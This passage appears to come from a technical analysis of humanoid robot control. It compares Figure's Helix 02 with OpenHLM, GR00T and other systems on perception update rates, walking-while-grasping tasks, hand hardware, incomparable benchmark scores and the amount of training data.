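OpenHLM is the published system most similar to Helix 02. It plans a series of movements, carries out up to 25 of them, and takes in new images about every 0.83 seconds. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s covers 42 cm in that time, which is much too far for an accurate grasp in mid-stride. Helix 02 sends new joint targets 200 times a second, but Figure hasn't said how often System 1 takes in a new image.

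The tasks reflect this limit. In 11 of Hu and colleagues' 12 tasks, the robot walks up to a table, shelf, drawer or bin, handles something and walks back. The scores show whether the legs can help with a job once the robot arrives, but provide much less evidence about whether it can keep walking while it picks something up.

The hardware also differs, as the G1 and X2 in these comparisons mostly used simple grippers, while Helix 02 controls fingers with touch sensors. When a gripper drops a can, the score falls under both joint and separate control, which may hide a difference between them. Better hands would cause fewer of these failures, so the choice of leg control could matter more.

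We also cannot rank Helix against these systems by their scores, because the tests differ. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 43.9% of Zheng and colleagues' real-world trials, 68.5% of Chen and colleagues' simulated trials and 69.7% of the simulated trials that Wang and colleagues cite. Helix 2.5's 56% was measured in unfamiliar homes, on chores in which missing one toy counts as a complete failure.

The amount of data may matter most. Hu and colleagues used 40 demonstrations per task, Jiang and colleagues 50, and Zheng and colleagues 200. Separate control has an advantage at that scale because it leaves less to learn. Figure already had about 500 hours of teleoperated examples for the first Helix, and that much data makes the extra outputs of joint control easier to learn.
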